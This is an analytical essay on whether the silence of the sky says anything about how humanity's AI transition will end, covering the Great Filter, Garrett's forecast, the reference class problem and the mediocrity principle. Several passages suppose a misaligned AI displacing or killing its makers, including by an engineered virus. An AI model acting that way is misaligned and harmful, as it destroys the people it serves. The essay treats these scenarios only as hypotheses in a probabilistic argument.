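# Whether alien AI transitions are a valid reference class for humanity's

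## The silent sky and the choice of a comparison class

Astronomers have found no accepted sign of a civilization beyond Earth. Some writers explain this absence by supposing that many other civilizations have arisen, that each went on to build artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than itself, and that the result usually kept it from ever becoming visible across space. Humanity is now trying to build such AI, so on this view it should expect a similar end. The argument uses other civilizations as a reference class, a set of cases whose outcomes serve to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case. Critics reply that the silence is evidence only about fates that nearly every civilization shares, or that humans differ too much from other builders of AI for the comparison to be very useful.

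### What is missing from the sky

For about sixty years astronomers have looked for technosignatures, the observable effects of technology, such as narrowband radio transmissions, laser pulses, huge structures passing in front of stars, and waste heat from very large-scale industry. No search has produced an accepted detection. Writers call this absence the Great Silence, and they call the puzzle of explaining it the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who discussed it with colleagues in 1950.

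Earth's technosignatures are faint at interstellar distances and, so far, brief, so astronomers could easily miss a civilization at our stage around a nearby star. It is harder to explain why nobody has settled here or rebuilt anything we can see. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Great Filter* (1998) that we should have expected both. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could use, and spreading does not require most of a population to want to go. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, other peoples explored instead. A civilization that gives its members some freedom to act on their views would therefore send somebody out sooner or later, and the fastest-growing colonies would come to outnumber the rest. Hanson allowed at most a million years for this, which is short compared with the age of the galaxy.

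The colonists would also be hard to overlook. Turning a star's asteroids into solar collectors would change the star's spectrum and brightness, and a more advanced population might take whole stars apart. Such spread counts as "visible expansion" if distant astronomers could detect it, whether the makers or their AI lead it. We see none. Natural processes alone explain the planets, the stars and other galaxies well.

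Some astronomers object that the search has barely begun. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) report this objection in *The Great Filter* and answer that we would already have noticed a wave of colonization across the galaxy. Their answer works for expansion on that scale, but silence is weak evidence about civilizations that stay small and quiet.

### The Great Filter as a product of three numbers

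Hanson's name for whatever makes it very improbable that a planet produces a civilization visible across space was the Great Filter. He listed nine steps on the way, from a suitable star system through self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life and tool-using animals to our present stage, and then to what he called a colonization explosion. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, compress the list into three quantities:

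- N, the number of potentially life-supporting planets in the observable universe, perhaps 10²²;
- p, the chance that such a planet produces a civilization at humanity's present level;
- q, the chance that a civilization at that level goes on to visible expansion.

The expected number of visibly expanding civilizations is then Npq. Astronomers have found none, which suggests that Npq is not much above 1. If planets succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − pq)ᴺ, which is very nearly e^(−Npq). If Npq is 1, that chance is 37%, so an empty sky would be unremarkable. If Npq is 10, it is about 1 in 22,000. With N at 10²², pq can therefore hardly be much larger than 10⁻²².

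Silence limits only the product. It leaves open how the improbability divides between p and q:

| If p is | planets that reach our stage number about | and q can be at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²² | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻² | 10²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |

If p is 10⁻²², the filter is early. Humanity has already passed it, and the silent sky gives no reason to think the later stages are hard. If p is 10⁻², a hundred billion billion planets have produced something like us, and practically all of those civilizations later failed. In that case the filter is late, meaning it acts after a civilization has reached roughly our present stage.

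The improbability can be spread across many steps. Wilman and colleagues work through a version of Hanson's scheme with nine hard biological steps, one step for getting the right star and planet, and one for a civilization not destroying itself. If each has a probability of 1%, the product is 10⁻²², low enough to leave the observable universe empty. Almost all of this filter comes before civilization arises, even though 99% of civilizations destroy themselves. A danger can therefore be terrible for the people facing it and still explain very little of why the sky is empty.

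The split between p and q is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped Mars was sterile. If life had started independently there, its first steps would look easy, and more of the improbability would have to lie in later steps, perhaps ones still ahead of us. Verendel and Häggström show that this reasoning depends on a background assumption. If universes tend to either favor or hinder complexity at every level, so that p and q rise and fall together, then finding life elsewhere could be good news.

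Earth's own success does not settle the value of p either, because any creatures who wonder about p will find that evolution got as far as them, whatever its value. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. Verendel and Häggström leave our existence out of their calculation for this reason, though they add that the point remains in dispute. No one has measured p or q, and the probability theorist David Aldous calls the Great Filter "highly speculative" in *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012).

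### How an AI transition could end

An AI transition is the period in which a civilization builds AI more capable than itself, together with its outcome. Humanity has not completed one, so the outcome belongs to q, along with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that might stop a civilization after our stage. Most of the endings that writers discuss fall under four heads:

- **Makers in control and expanding.** The AI does what its makers intend, and they spread through space with its help.
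- **Misaligned AI expanding.** The AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend, displaces them, and spreads without them.
- **Destruction of both.** Neither the makers nor any working AI survives.
- **Lasting confinement to one planet.** The makers, the AI or both survive, but they never spread.

Confinement has had less attention than destruction, but it could happen in several ways. Hanson's blog post *Beware Future Filters* lists a totalitarian order that ends growth as one candidate for a late filter. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) mentions the cost of settlement, the difficulty of governing for as long as settlement would take, and physical limits on travel.

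Destruction and confinement would both leave the sky silent, as we observe it. Expansion by a misaligned AI presumably would not, which is why *Beware Future Filters* excludes it from the late filters. But visibility is a poor guide to how an AI's makers fared. An AI that killed its makers and then stayed at home would count as confinement, and through a telescope it could look much like a contented society that had decided not to travel.

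### Garrett's forecast

Bailey (2023) used the Great Filter to warn about the risks of human technology. The radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, went further and estimated that a technical civilization typically lasts less than 200 years.

Garrett assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that each develops AI, and then superintelligence, early in its technical history. Rival groups turn AI into weapons, and decisions made at machine speed could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. A civilization that avoids this may still be destroyed by its own superintelligence, which could come to regard living creatures as a drain on energy and space and remove them, for instance with an engineered virus. Settling several planets would offer some protection, since the others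 could learn from a disaster on one. But AI depends mostly on computation and advances quickly, while spaceflight is constrained by energy, materials and a hostile environment, so the disaster tends to come before a civilization has settled a second planet. Garrett estimates that technical civilizations therefore last 100 to 200 years.

He then uses the Drake equation, a 1961 formula for the number of civilizations in our galaxy that are using radio at a given time, to compare this lifetime with the silence. This count is narrower than Npq, which covers visibly expanding civilizations across the whole observable universe. The equation multiplies the star formation rate by a series of factors (how many stars have planets, how many of those planets suit life, and how many of those develop life, intelligence and technology) and by L, the number of years a civilization keeps transmitting. Garrett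 assumes that the astronomical terms multiply to 0.1 a year and the biological and technological ones to an optimistic 0.1. The number of civilizations is then 0.01 × L, which comes to one or two, few enough that searches could easily have missed them.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that short lifetimes are compatible with silence. Garrett notes that biologists prefer values many orders of magnitude below his for the chances that life, intelligence and technology arise. Suppose the right figure is one in a million instead of one in ten. Then even if civilizations lasted a million years, the galaxy would contain an average of only 0.1 at any time, and we would hear nothing even if AI disasters never happened.

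The silence could also have causes other than AI. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) offers biological weapons as an explanation. If a million people have the means to end their civilization and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, half of all civilizations would be gone after about 700 years. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) proposes gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from deep space, as perhaps the closest thing now known to a Great Filter. Wilman and colleagues object to Garrett that other threats civilizations create for themselves could have much the same result.

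They also argue that a superintelligence would be better suited than its makers to interstellar travel if it outlived them, and that whether it would threaten itself is speculative. Garrett concedes the point about travel and concludes from the absence of galaxy-wide civilizations that the machines must perish too. The nuclear war he describes would destroy the AI along with everyone else, but the engineered virus would not. In that case his argument needs something else to destroy the superintelligence afterwards, and he describes no such mechanism.

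Garrett's information about other civilizations comes from Earth, and this matters most for the choice of a reference class. He observes that AI is advancing faster than spaceflight here, expects the same pattern in every emerging technical civilization, and then applies that generalization to humanity as a warning that it must regulate AI quickly. His only evidence from the sky is the absence of conspicuous civilizations. Regulation may well be urgent, but nearly all the support for that in Garrett's paper consists of claims about AI on Earth, which would be just as strong or weak if the galaxy were full of other civilizations.

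### One case, many classes

Garrett's step from "all technical civilizations" to "us" raises an old problem in probability that insurers face every day. Suppose a fifty-year-old woman who lives in a village and drives a sports car wants to know her chance of an accident this year. Her insurer's records (the figures are invented) show accidents for 3% of drivers aged fifty, 8% of people who drive that car and 2% of drivers in the village. Each figure is correct for its group, but she belongs to all three groups, and it isn't obvious that any of the figures is her own chance of an accident.

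The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), in a passage that *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes. His example was a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, whose estimated chance of dying depends on whether we compare him with men of forty or with tuberculosis patients. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The insurer should therefore prefer fifty-year-olds who drive that sports car to fifty-year-olds in general, provided there are enough of them. If it narrows the class further, to fifty-year-old teachers with that car in that village, only one person is left and there is no useful record.

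Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty arises in some form for versions of all the main interpretations of probability, not just the one that defines probability as a frequency within a group. These interpretations include the subjectivist view, on which a probability is a degree of belief. So a person who says that their estimate of an AI catastrophe is just a personal degree of belief still has to decide which comparisons should shape it.

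*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot resolve it for one individual. Such tools can therefore help an insurer, who forecasts many cases, more than they can help anyone forecasting humanity's single AI transition.

Humanity also belongs to many classes: inhabited planets, technical civilizations, civilizations that build AI, and civilizations that build it by training on their own writings while companies and states compete. Reichenbach preferred narrow classes, which favors the last of these, but he also required reliable statistics, and none of these classes has them because nobody has a record of even one completed AI transition. The silence of the sky gives us only an upper limit on how often planets produce civilizations that visibly expand.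 If the filter is early, we may be the only civilization that builds AI.

Without records, the argument has to rest on a judgement that the cases are alike in the sense statisticians call exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable when nothing we know gives us a reason to expect different results from one than from another, so swapping the results of any two would not change the probability of the overall pattern. The cases don't have to be identical, because exchangeability depends on what we know about them. Two drivers of the same age are exchangeable to an insurer who knows only their ages, even if they differ in many other ways, but not once the insurer learns that one of them has crashed three times. We know a great deal about humanity and next to nothing about any other civilization, but that makes the cases non-exchangeable only if some of what we know bears on how an AI transition ends,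 and in a direction we can identify.

How much such knowledge could matter depends on whether the outcome is convergent or contingent. A convergent outcome is one that nearly all civilizations reach despite different starting points. If every sufficiently capable AI escapes its makers' control, however they built it, then loss of control is convergent, and the details of human institutions hardly affect whether it happens. A contingent outcome depends on particulars that vary between civilizations, such as which training method engineers found first or whether builders were racing a rival. For a contingent outcome, even a complete record of alien transitions would give only an average over those particulars, and a forecaster who knew humanity's particulars could have good reason to depart from that average.

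The disputed question is whether humanity's AI transition is exchangeable with those of other civilizations in the respects that determine how such transitions end. If it is, the silence of those civilizations should change what we expect of our own transition.

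## The argument that silence constrains only what happens to nearly everyone

One objection to forecasting our AI transition from the silent sky is that silence is evidence only about fates that nearly all civilizations share. It grew out of a debate among astronomers about why aliens have not come here, and it runs as follows:

1. If many planets have produced civilizations at our stage, nearly all of those civilizations failed to expand visibly.
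2. An explanation that covers only some of them, or even most, leaves enough others to fill the sky.
3. Fates that depend on a civilization's particulars, such as its politics or the way it builds AI, vary from one civilization to another.
4. Such fates therefore cannot explain the silence, and only a convergent outcome could.
5. The silence is therefore no evidence about our AI transition, so far as that depends on our own particulars.

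The points about numbers are sound, but the last two steps omit the possibility that civilizations could all fail in different ways.

### Every civilization, at every time

Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. Like Hanson after him, Hart thought settlers could cross most of the galaxy quickly, in 650,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light or about twice that if they paused between voyages. A civilization with a head start of two million years would therefore have had ample time to get here. Hart called most explanations for the absence of visitors sociological. For example, advanced species might prefer spiritual contemplation, destroy themselves in nuclear wars, or have set Earth aside as a nature reserve.

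Hart thought all of these explanations had the same weakness. Each works only if it holds for every species, whatever its biology or politics, and at every stage of its history after it becomes able to travel between stars. A taste for contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of a planet around Vega did not come here in 600,000 BC, but a thousand years later their culture might have changed and they might have preferred to travel. Even if they never changed, that would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. A mechanism that works 50% or even 90% of the time is not enough. Hart wrote that one or two civilizations might have destroyed themselves in a nuclear war, but he found it implausible that every one of 10,000 did.

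He added that we should not expect to find a theory that predicts such uniform behavior, because the only technological species we can study has neither destroyed itself nor withdrawn into contemplation. This point is weaker than the rest of his case, because an observer selection effect makes our survival so far poor evidence of how often species survive.

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the error Hart identified, which is to take an explanation that could fit one culture of one species and apply it to every culture of every species. A defender could reply that only a few spacefaring species have ever arisen, so only a few need to behave alike, but Wright and colleagues point out that this concedes Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare. Anders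 Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Universe Today that such explanations make "the strongest sociological claim ever", that every individual in every society of every civilization behaves the same way.

Hart's demand for uniformity over time matters less if an AI transition ends in extinction than if it leaves a civilization that chooses to stay at home. That civilization would have to keep making the same choice for millions of years. Extinction is permanent, so it has to happen only once on any given planet, though it still has to happen on nearly all of them.

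Brin (1983), in *The 'Great Silence'*, turned Hart's point into a general assumption that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. If only one species in a hundred survived an early crisis, the survivors would settle into a long maturity and come to dominate the galaxy. Brin therefore looked for mechanisms that could enforce conformity, such as "deadly probes", self-copying machines that a single hostile civilization sends out to destroy the others. Perhaps only one species in 10,000 would build them, but one would be enough. Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) quotes Brin's conclusion that only deadly probes and "ecological holocaust", in which waves of settlers ruin the planets they occupy, fit both the observations and his assumption about diversity.

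In both cases the damage reaches a planet from outside. AI transitions happen separately on each planet, and no outside force makes them all end alike. If they do, the cause must be something in the technology or in the kind of society that can build it.

### How reliable a late filter must be

In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) applied similar reasoning to disasters. A late filter has to stop virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations. He therefore ruled out asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes as candidates, because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them, and some of those could go on to colonize the universe. He also ruled out collapses like those of the Roman and Mayan civilizations, because a species on a planet billions of years older than ours could have failed a thousand times and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago.

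He thought the most likely candidate was a technology that virtually all advanced civilizations eventually discover and that almost always leads to existential disaster, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Technology is a better candidate than motives or politics because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. If those laws allow a weapon that anyone could make in a kitchen and that could kill a whole species, both peaceful and warlike species would eventually discover it, and one reckless individual in either kind of species could use it.

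Howell (2014), in *How the 'Great Filter' could affect tech advances in space*, reported a similar view from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who was studying the risk of human extinction. Snyder-Beattie thought it would be extraordinary if every civilization met the same kind of political failure over something like climate change, and suggested machine intelligence and widely available biotechnology as more general possibilities. In the same article Hanson objected, as he does in *Beware Future Filters*, that such machines would leave traces of their own. So for AI to explain the silence, nearly every civilization must build it, and it must nearly always end in disaster. The disaster must also nearly always leave no AI able or willing to expand, a condition Bostrom did not list separately.

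How near to "always" this has to be depends on how many other civilizations have reached our stage. If they succeed or fail independently, the failure rate at which there is an even chance that none of them expands is:

| Other civilizations at our stage | Failure rate for an even chance of an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.993% |
| 10 billion | 99.999999993% |

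The risks people usually estimate for humanity are much smaller than a Great Filter needs, which is something like 99.99%. Armstrong (2017), in *The Great Filter isn't magic either*, supposed for illustration that the overall risk of nuclear war is 10%. One new paper then shows that earlier estimates missed key facts and lowers the figure to 5%, while another uses a large and well-tested model to raise it to 20%. Armstrong argued that the first paper is usually better support for nuclear war as the Great Filter. Both new figures are far too low for a filter, but the first paper also shows that the estimates are unreliable, so the true risk could be very different. The second paper makes a further large rise unlikely. Someone who fears a late filter should therefore worry more about risks whose size is very uncertain than about risks that are known to be fairly high.

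This advice depends on what the percentage means. A 20% risk could mean that one civilization in five destroys itself, in which case the other four would soon be visible. It could also express a forecaster's doubt between two theories: a 20% chance that advanced AI destroys virtually everyone who builds it, and an 80% chance that it destroys almost nobody. On that reading AI is a serious candidate for a late filter, even though the forecaster's figure is only 20%. Armstrong himself said in passing that AI is not a Great Filter. But many of the 10% and 20% estimates that people give for an AI catastrophe probably contain some doubt of this kind, and silence cannot rule out AI as a filter merely because the average is low. (How forecasters should treat risks that vary between civilizations is a statistical problem of its own.)

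Bostrom's exclusion of chance disasters also needs a qualification, because a purely random hazard can stop almost every civilization that remains exposed to it for long enough. Asteroids make a poor filter because large impacts rarely happen within the few centuries a civilization may need to start settling space, not because they are random. In the biological-weapons example above, each civilization faces a 0.1% chance of destruction every year. About 37% would survive 1,000 years of that, but only about one in 22,000 would survive 10,000 years.

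### Whether separate causes can explain a universal result

Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, turned Brin's assumption into a rule, "non-exclusivity", that favors explanations with fewer independent local causes. One civilization destroying itself in a nuclear war would not explain the silence. The silence would make sense if every civilization did so soon after inventing nuclear weapons, but then many unconnected wars would have to end the same way. Ćirković called this kind of explanation "soft". He gave a gamma-ray burst as an example of a "hard" one, because it could cause mass extinctions across a large part of the galaxy at once. By this standard AI disasters are a soft explanation, since each would happen on its own planet for local reasons.

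The number of causes is a poor measure of coincidence, however. If each of 10,000 civilizations had an even chance of nuclear war, 10,000 wars would be an extraordinary coincidence. If something about nuclear weapons made war 99.999% likely wherever anyone built them, the same 10,000 wars would be unsurprising, even though each would still have its own local cause. Anyone who proposes such a high probability should have to explain it, but the explanation doesn't require the wars to have few causes.

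Non-exclusivity also competes with other assumptions that Ćirković wanted to keep. He derived the paradox from five of them together:

- realism, on which we are right that there are no traces of aliens;
- naturalism, on which life and intelligence have natural origins;
- gradualism, on which the processes we see today also shaped the past;
- the mediocrity principle (he also calls it Copernicanism), the rule that we should assume we are typical unless we have evidence that we are not;
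- non-exclusivity itself.

If these five assumptions lead to a paradox, any solution has to give up at least one of them. An early filter makes Earth exceptional, which violates the mediocrity principle. Gamma-ray bursts that hold back life across the galaxy violate gradualism. Violating non-exclusivity therefore cannot be enough to rule an explanation out. A critic of soft explanations would have to show that there is more reason to keep non-exclusivity than whichever assumption a rival explanation gives up, and the definition of non-exclusivity doesn't provide that reason.

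Writers sympathetic to the non-exclusivity rule, which requires an explanation of the silence to apply to nearly every civilization, have partly accepted that several narrower explanations could work together. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence) objects that catastrophic explanations usually fail this rule, but allows that a "patchwork solution" combining several explanations may be the best available. *Formalizing the Fermi paradox and combining consistent explanatory hypotheses* also considers combining explanations that do not contradict one another.

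### A review of the social explanations

Shkurko (2024), in *The social science perspective on the Fermi paradox*, reviewed what the study of human societies implies about explanations of the silence. He thought explanations based on motives were the least plausible, because they attribute a motive that some humans have to every intelligent species for all time, although the clearest lesson of human experience is that motives vary. He allowed that this variety matters less for projects too big for an individual or a small group. If sending a ship to another star takes the cooperation of most of a society, a few enthusiasts cannot do it alone, and they would also have to keep the project going beyond their own lifetimes.

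Shkurko took limits on what societies can do more seriously. Organized science is a recent invention, and on Earth early projects like Apollo needed rivalry between powerful states to get funding. Governments rarely plan more than a few decades ahead, while settling other star systems could take thousands of years. But the Soviet Union and the United States both succeeded in early space exploration despite their opposed political systems, and smaller groups become able to take on such projects as economies and technology develop. He doubted that institutions could hold back every civilization.

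His third group of explanations concerns unintended consequences and includes a proposal by da Silva (2022) that technological civilizations pass through a dangerous "bottleneck" lasting between 100 and a few thousand years. In Shkurko's version, it begins when a society can destroy itself, which on Earth he dates to the early 1960s, and ends when it has self-sufficient colonies in space. New tools of control, including AI, allow more and larger projects, and the danger is that the combined effects of these projects exceed what the tools can control. For example, governments tried to write rules for AI only after it had reached the mass market. Shkurko found this plausible as a risk but saw no evidence that it must end in disaster. He also noticed that the main support for da Silva's bottleneck is the silence itself. Inferring the bottleneck from the silence and then using it to explain the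 silence is circular. The bottleneck may also be too short to explain the silence alone, since at the 0.1% annual risk used above, more than a third of civilizations would survive 1,000 years of it.

Shkurko concluded that none of these barriers is inevitable. He thinks the most plausible explanation is that civilizations are rare enough for several partial barriers to keep them out of sight, at least until some break through. Rarity greatly lowers the share of civilizations that the barriers must stop, as the table above shows. If only ten others have reached our stage, barriers that stop 93% of them give an even chance that we see none, so the explanation doesn't require a failure rate with ten nines in it.

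His reason for not relying on rarity alone is less convincing. He thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the chance of a planet producing a civilization were so close to one divided by the number of planets that exactly one civilization appeared. But as Bostrom points out, the universe may extend infinitely far beyond the part we can observe. If it does, civilizations will arise somewhere however small the chance is, and if the chance is very small, each will see no others, without any coincidence being needed.

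### A common outcome without a common cause

"Silence constrains only what happens to nearly everyone" can mean at least three things, and the case for one of them is easily mistaken for a case for the others:

- one cause acts everywhere;
- one outcome occurs everywhere;
- silence is no evidence about humanity.

Hart's argument is about outcomes. If many civilizations have reached our stage, nearly all of them must have failed to expand visibly. It does not follow that the same thing stopped them all. Take 100,000 civilizations and five independent hazards, each of which stops 90% of those that face it. The hazards and their order are invented:

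| Hazard | Civilizations that face it | Civilizations it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 1,000 | 900 |
| AI disaster that leaves nothing able to expand | 100 | 90 |
| Failure to settle other planets | 10 | 9 |

If five independent hazards each let 10% of civilizations past, one civilization in 100,000 gets through all five. None of these hazards meets Bostrom's condition, and each stops only 90% of civilizations, far short of Armstrong's 99.99%. Anyone who tested them one at a time would dismiss all five as explanations of the silence. Yet together they would leave Hart's 10,000 civilizations with about a 90% chance of producing no visible expansion. For 10 billion civilizations, it would take about ten such hazards. A commenter on Armstrong's post made the same point, that if advanced civilizations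 destroy themselves, the reason need not be anything specific.

The table also shows that a hazard can end few civilizations and still be very dangerous to those that face it. The AI disaster accounts for fewer than one in a thousand of the failures because most civilizations never get that far, but it stops nine out of ten that do. If the galaxy's history looked like this, AI would rarely have ended an alien civilization, yet a civilization about to build advanced AI would still have good reason to fear it.

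The multiplication works only if the hazards are independent. Suppose one civilization in a hundred is unusually careful and has a 90% chance of getting past each hazard, while the rest have about a 9% chance. Each hazard alone would still stop 90% of civilizations. But 59% of the careful ones would get through all five, so about one civilization in 170 would succeed overall, and a galaxy with 10,000 civilizations at our stage would produce about 59 expansions. This is the best form of Hart and Brin's appeal to diversity. A series of separate hazards explains the silence only if hardly any civilizations are good at surviving all of them, and we have no evidence about how common such civilizations are.

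### Whether contingency exempts humanity

Silence can also be evidence about our path even if that path is contingent. Suppose that 10 billion civilizations have reached our stage and built AI in very different ways. Perhaps only one in a million did it roughly as we are doing it, by training large models while companies and states compete. That is still 10,000 civilizations on something like our path, and none of them has expanded visibly. By the earlier table, the path would need a failure rate of about 99.993% to give even odds of that result. The silence would then be strong evidence about a highly contingent path, because so many others had taken it. This evidence would not apply to us if almost no one else had taken our path, or if we had some advantage that the others on it lacked.

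Bostrom concluded that if nearly all civilizations at our stage fail, we have "no reason to think that we will be any luckier". This inference assumes that we are exchangeable with those civilizations. Showing that our institutions or training methods are unusual would not be enough to refute it, because the civilizations that failed were presumably unusual in their own ways.

Silence is uninformative on some questions. If misaligned AI and AI under its makers' control would both expand, as Hanson's remark about robots suggests, then an empty sky means that few civilizations reached either result. It doesn't show how often the makers would keep control among those that did. Someone mainly worried about losing control to an expanding AI will therefore learn very little from the sky about how likely that is.

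All of this assumes that many civilizations have reached our stage, which nobody knows. Armstrong compared an early filter, a late filter and no filter, and observed that silence rules out the last without changing the relative odds of the other two. If someone began with 30% on an early filter, 10% on a late one and 60% on none, silence would raise the probability of a late filter to 25%. If they began with 90%, 5% and 5%, it would rise only to about 5.3%. So the strength of silence as evidence about humanity's prospects depends heavily on how hard we already thought it was for a planet to get as far as ours.

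Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that we should have taken an early filter seriously all along. In their simplest illustration, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilization, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy would then be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny. They also argue that the actual uncertainty about the origin of life is far wider, and that pessimism about human survival based on the silence is "unfounded". Their result is good evidence that we don't need a late filter to explain the silence, but it does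 not rule one out, and it is little evidence about what our chances would be if there were one.

If there is a late filter, the benefit of a safer way of building AI depends on whether the filter has one cause or several. Suppose a single AI hazard stops 99,999 civilizations in 100,000, and we find a way of building AI that cuts our own risk from it to 10%. Our chance of getting through rises from one in 100,000 to 90%. If instead there are five independent hazards that each stop 90% of civilizations, and we make the same improvement to the AI hazard alone, our chance rises from one in 100,000 to only nine in 100,000. We would observe the same silence in either case. Hart's argument gives no reason to prefer the single cause, so a forecaster who attributes the silence to AI needs evidence other than the silence itself.

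## Arguments that humanity is typical and arguments that it is an exception

Garrett and Bostrom both treated humanity as typical. Garrett assumed that other civilizations develop AI much as humans do, and Bostrom assumed that humans would be no luckier than the civilizations that had already failed. Critics reply that humans probably differ from other builders of AI in how they train it, what they value and how well they cooperate. If other civilizations exist, they surely differ from us in all these ways, but a difference should change our forecast only if we know something about how it affects the chance of disaster.

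### Assuming that we are typical

The usual reason for treating humanity as typical is the mediocrity principle, which holds that something should be presumed typical unless there is evidence otherwise. It grew out of astronomy, where the cosmologist Hermann Bondi wrote in 1952 of a "Copernican principle" that Earth is in a typical position.

*Terrestrial Life in Light of the Copernican Principle* (2024) uses this idea to answer the objection that we cannot generalize from life on Earth because it is our only example. Generalizing would be safe if life were the same everywhere, so the objection has force only if life elsewhere is different. But assuming that it is different gives Earth a special status, which the principle forbids. Garrett could likewise reply that anyone who objects to his generalizing from human AI must be assuming that aliens do things differently.

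This reply requires the objector to believe that life elsewhere is different from life on Earth, but the objector needs only to be unsure whether it is the same. Similarly, someone who has eaten one meal in a country can decline to describe its cuisine without believing that the other meals are different.

*Superhabitable Worlds* (2014) distinguishes two readings of the mediocrity principle. On the first, an item drawn at random is more likely to come from the largest group than from any smaller one, which is a truism. On the second, which searches for inhabited planets tend to rely on, Earth must belong to the largest group because we have "drawn" it. Nobody can show that Earth was drawn at random, and even if it was, it would be a single sample.

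Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, illustrate the problem with an urn. Someone tells us that a ball from the urn is white, and under the mediocrity principle we would conclude that white balls are typical. How much we learn depends on how the person chose the ball. If they drew it at random, and every proportion of white balls was equally likely beforehand, the probability that most of the balls are white rises from 50% to 75%. If they searched the urn until they found a white ball, we learn only that it contained at least one. Because of the observer selection effect, our existence may be more like the second case.

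We know even less about AI transitions. Humanity has not completed its own, so we do not yet know how it will turn out, and our failure to detect alien civilizations gives us only indirect information about the others.

It is also unclear which population we should treat humanity as a sample from. Garriga and Vilenkin define the principle of mediocrity as the requirement that our civilization be typical of all the civilizations in the universe. Smolin (2004), in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, objects that we are typical of some collections and not of others, so the principle is empty until somebody specifies the collection. We can make ourselves typical by choosing a narrow enough one. As Balbi and Lingam point out, Earth is bound to be typical of planets that are similar to Earth. They mention Bostrom's "self-sampling assumption" as a way around this. It says we should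 reason as if we were a random sample of all the observers in our reference class. But we would still have to choose the class, just as insurers have to choose which group to use when they estimate a person's risk.

Another danger is favoring a theory about the rest of the universe because it would make humans typical. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, imagine one theory that predicts intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere and another that predicts none. Jupiter is so large that its inhabitants would far outnumber us, so humans would be atypical of the solar system's intelligent beings if the first theory were true. It would be absurd to reject the theory on that ground.

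We cannot infer that most civilizations train AI on their own writings merely because humans would otherwise be unusual. Astronomers have come close to reasoning like this. *SETI in 2020* (2021) describes a study which argued that most habitable planets are in elliptical galaxies. Whitmire then argued that our living in a spiral galaxy would violate the mediocrity principle, and proposed reasons why elliptical galaxies might not be so habitable. Those reasons may be good, but they need evidence beyond the mediocrity principle.

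Cosmologists face a similar problem when they compare theories of many universes. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) concludes that we cannot simply assume we are typical, because that assumption can change what a theory predicts, and the data may support a different assumption better.

A weaker claim is compatible with all of these objections. Until we know of a relevant difference between humanity's transition and the others, we should treat them as exchangeable and make the same forecast for each. This doesn't require humanity to be average in any respect. If half of all transitions ended in disaster and half went well, neither outcome would be typical, but we would still give each civilization a 50% chance of disaster before its transition began.

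### Riché's argument for similarity

Many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, think human extinction would be an enormous loss because nobody would then make good use of the stars. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché (2025) uses the weaker claim to ask what follows for this view if other civilizations would claim most of those stars anyway.

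How much it matters whether humanity spreads into space depends on how well other civilizations would use the same resources. Under Riché's Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, humanity's spacefaring civilization would produce about as much expected value per unit of resources as others would. If so, longtermists should worry less about whether humanity spreads into space and more about whether its AI will have good values if it does. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Riché quotes, had already called a view of this kind reasonable in 2023.

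Riché's first argument for the hypothesis is that we may know too little about how a civilization's ancestors affect its far future to expect more from one species than from another. In a later post, *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, he says we should move far from the mediocrity principle only if humanity is strongly abnormal.

Suppose humans are kinder than nine in ten intelligent species. This makes their far future better only if kind people control the most powerful institutions, those people pass their kindness on to their AI, the AI stays kind as it redesigns itself, and its kindness still has the same good effects after a million years. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, the expected advantage is a sixteenth of what it would be if all four were certain to hold.

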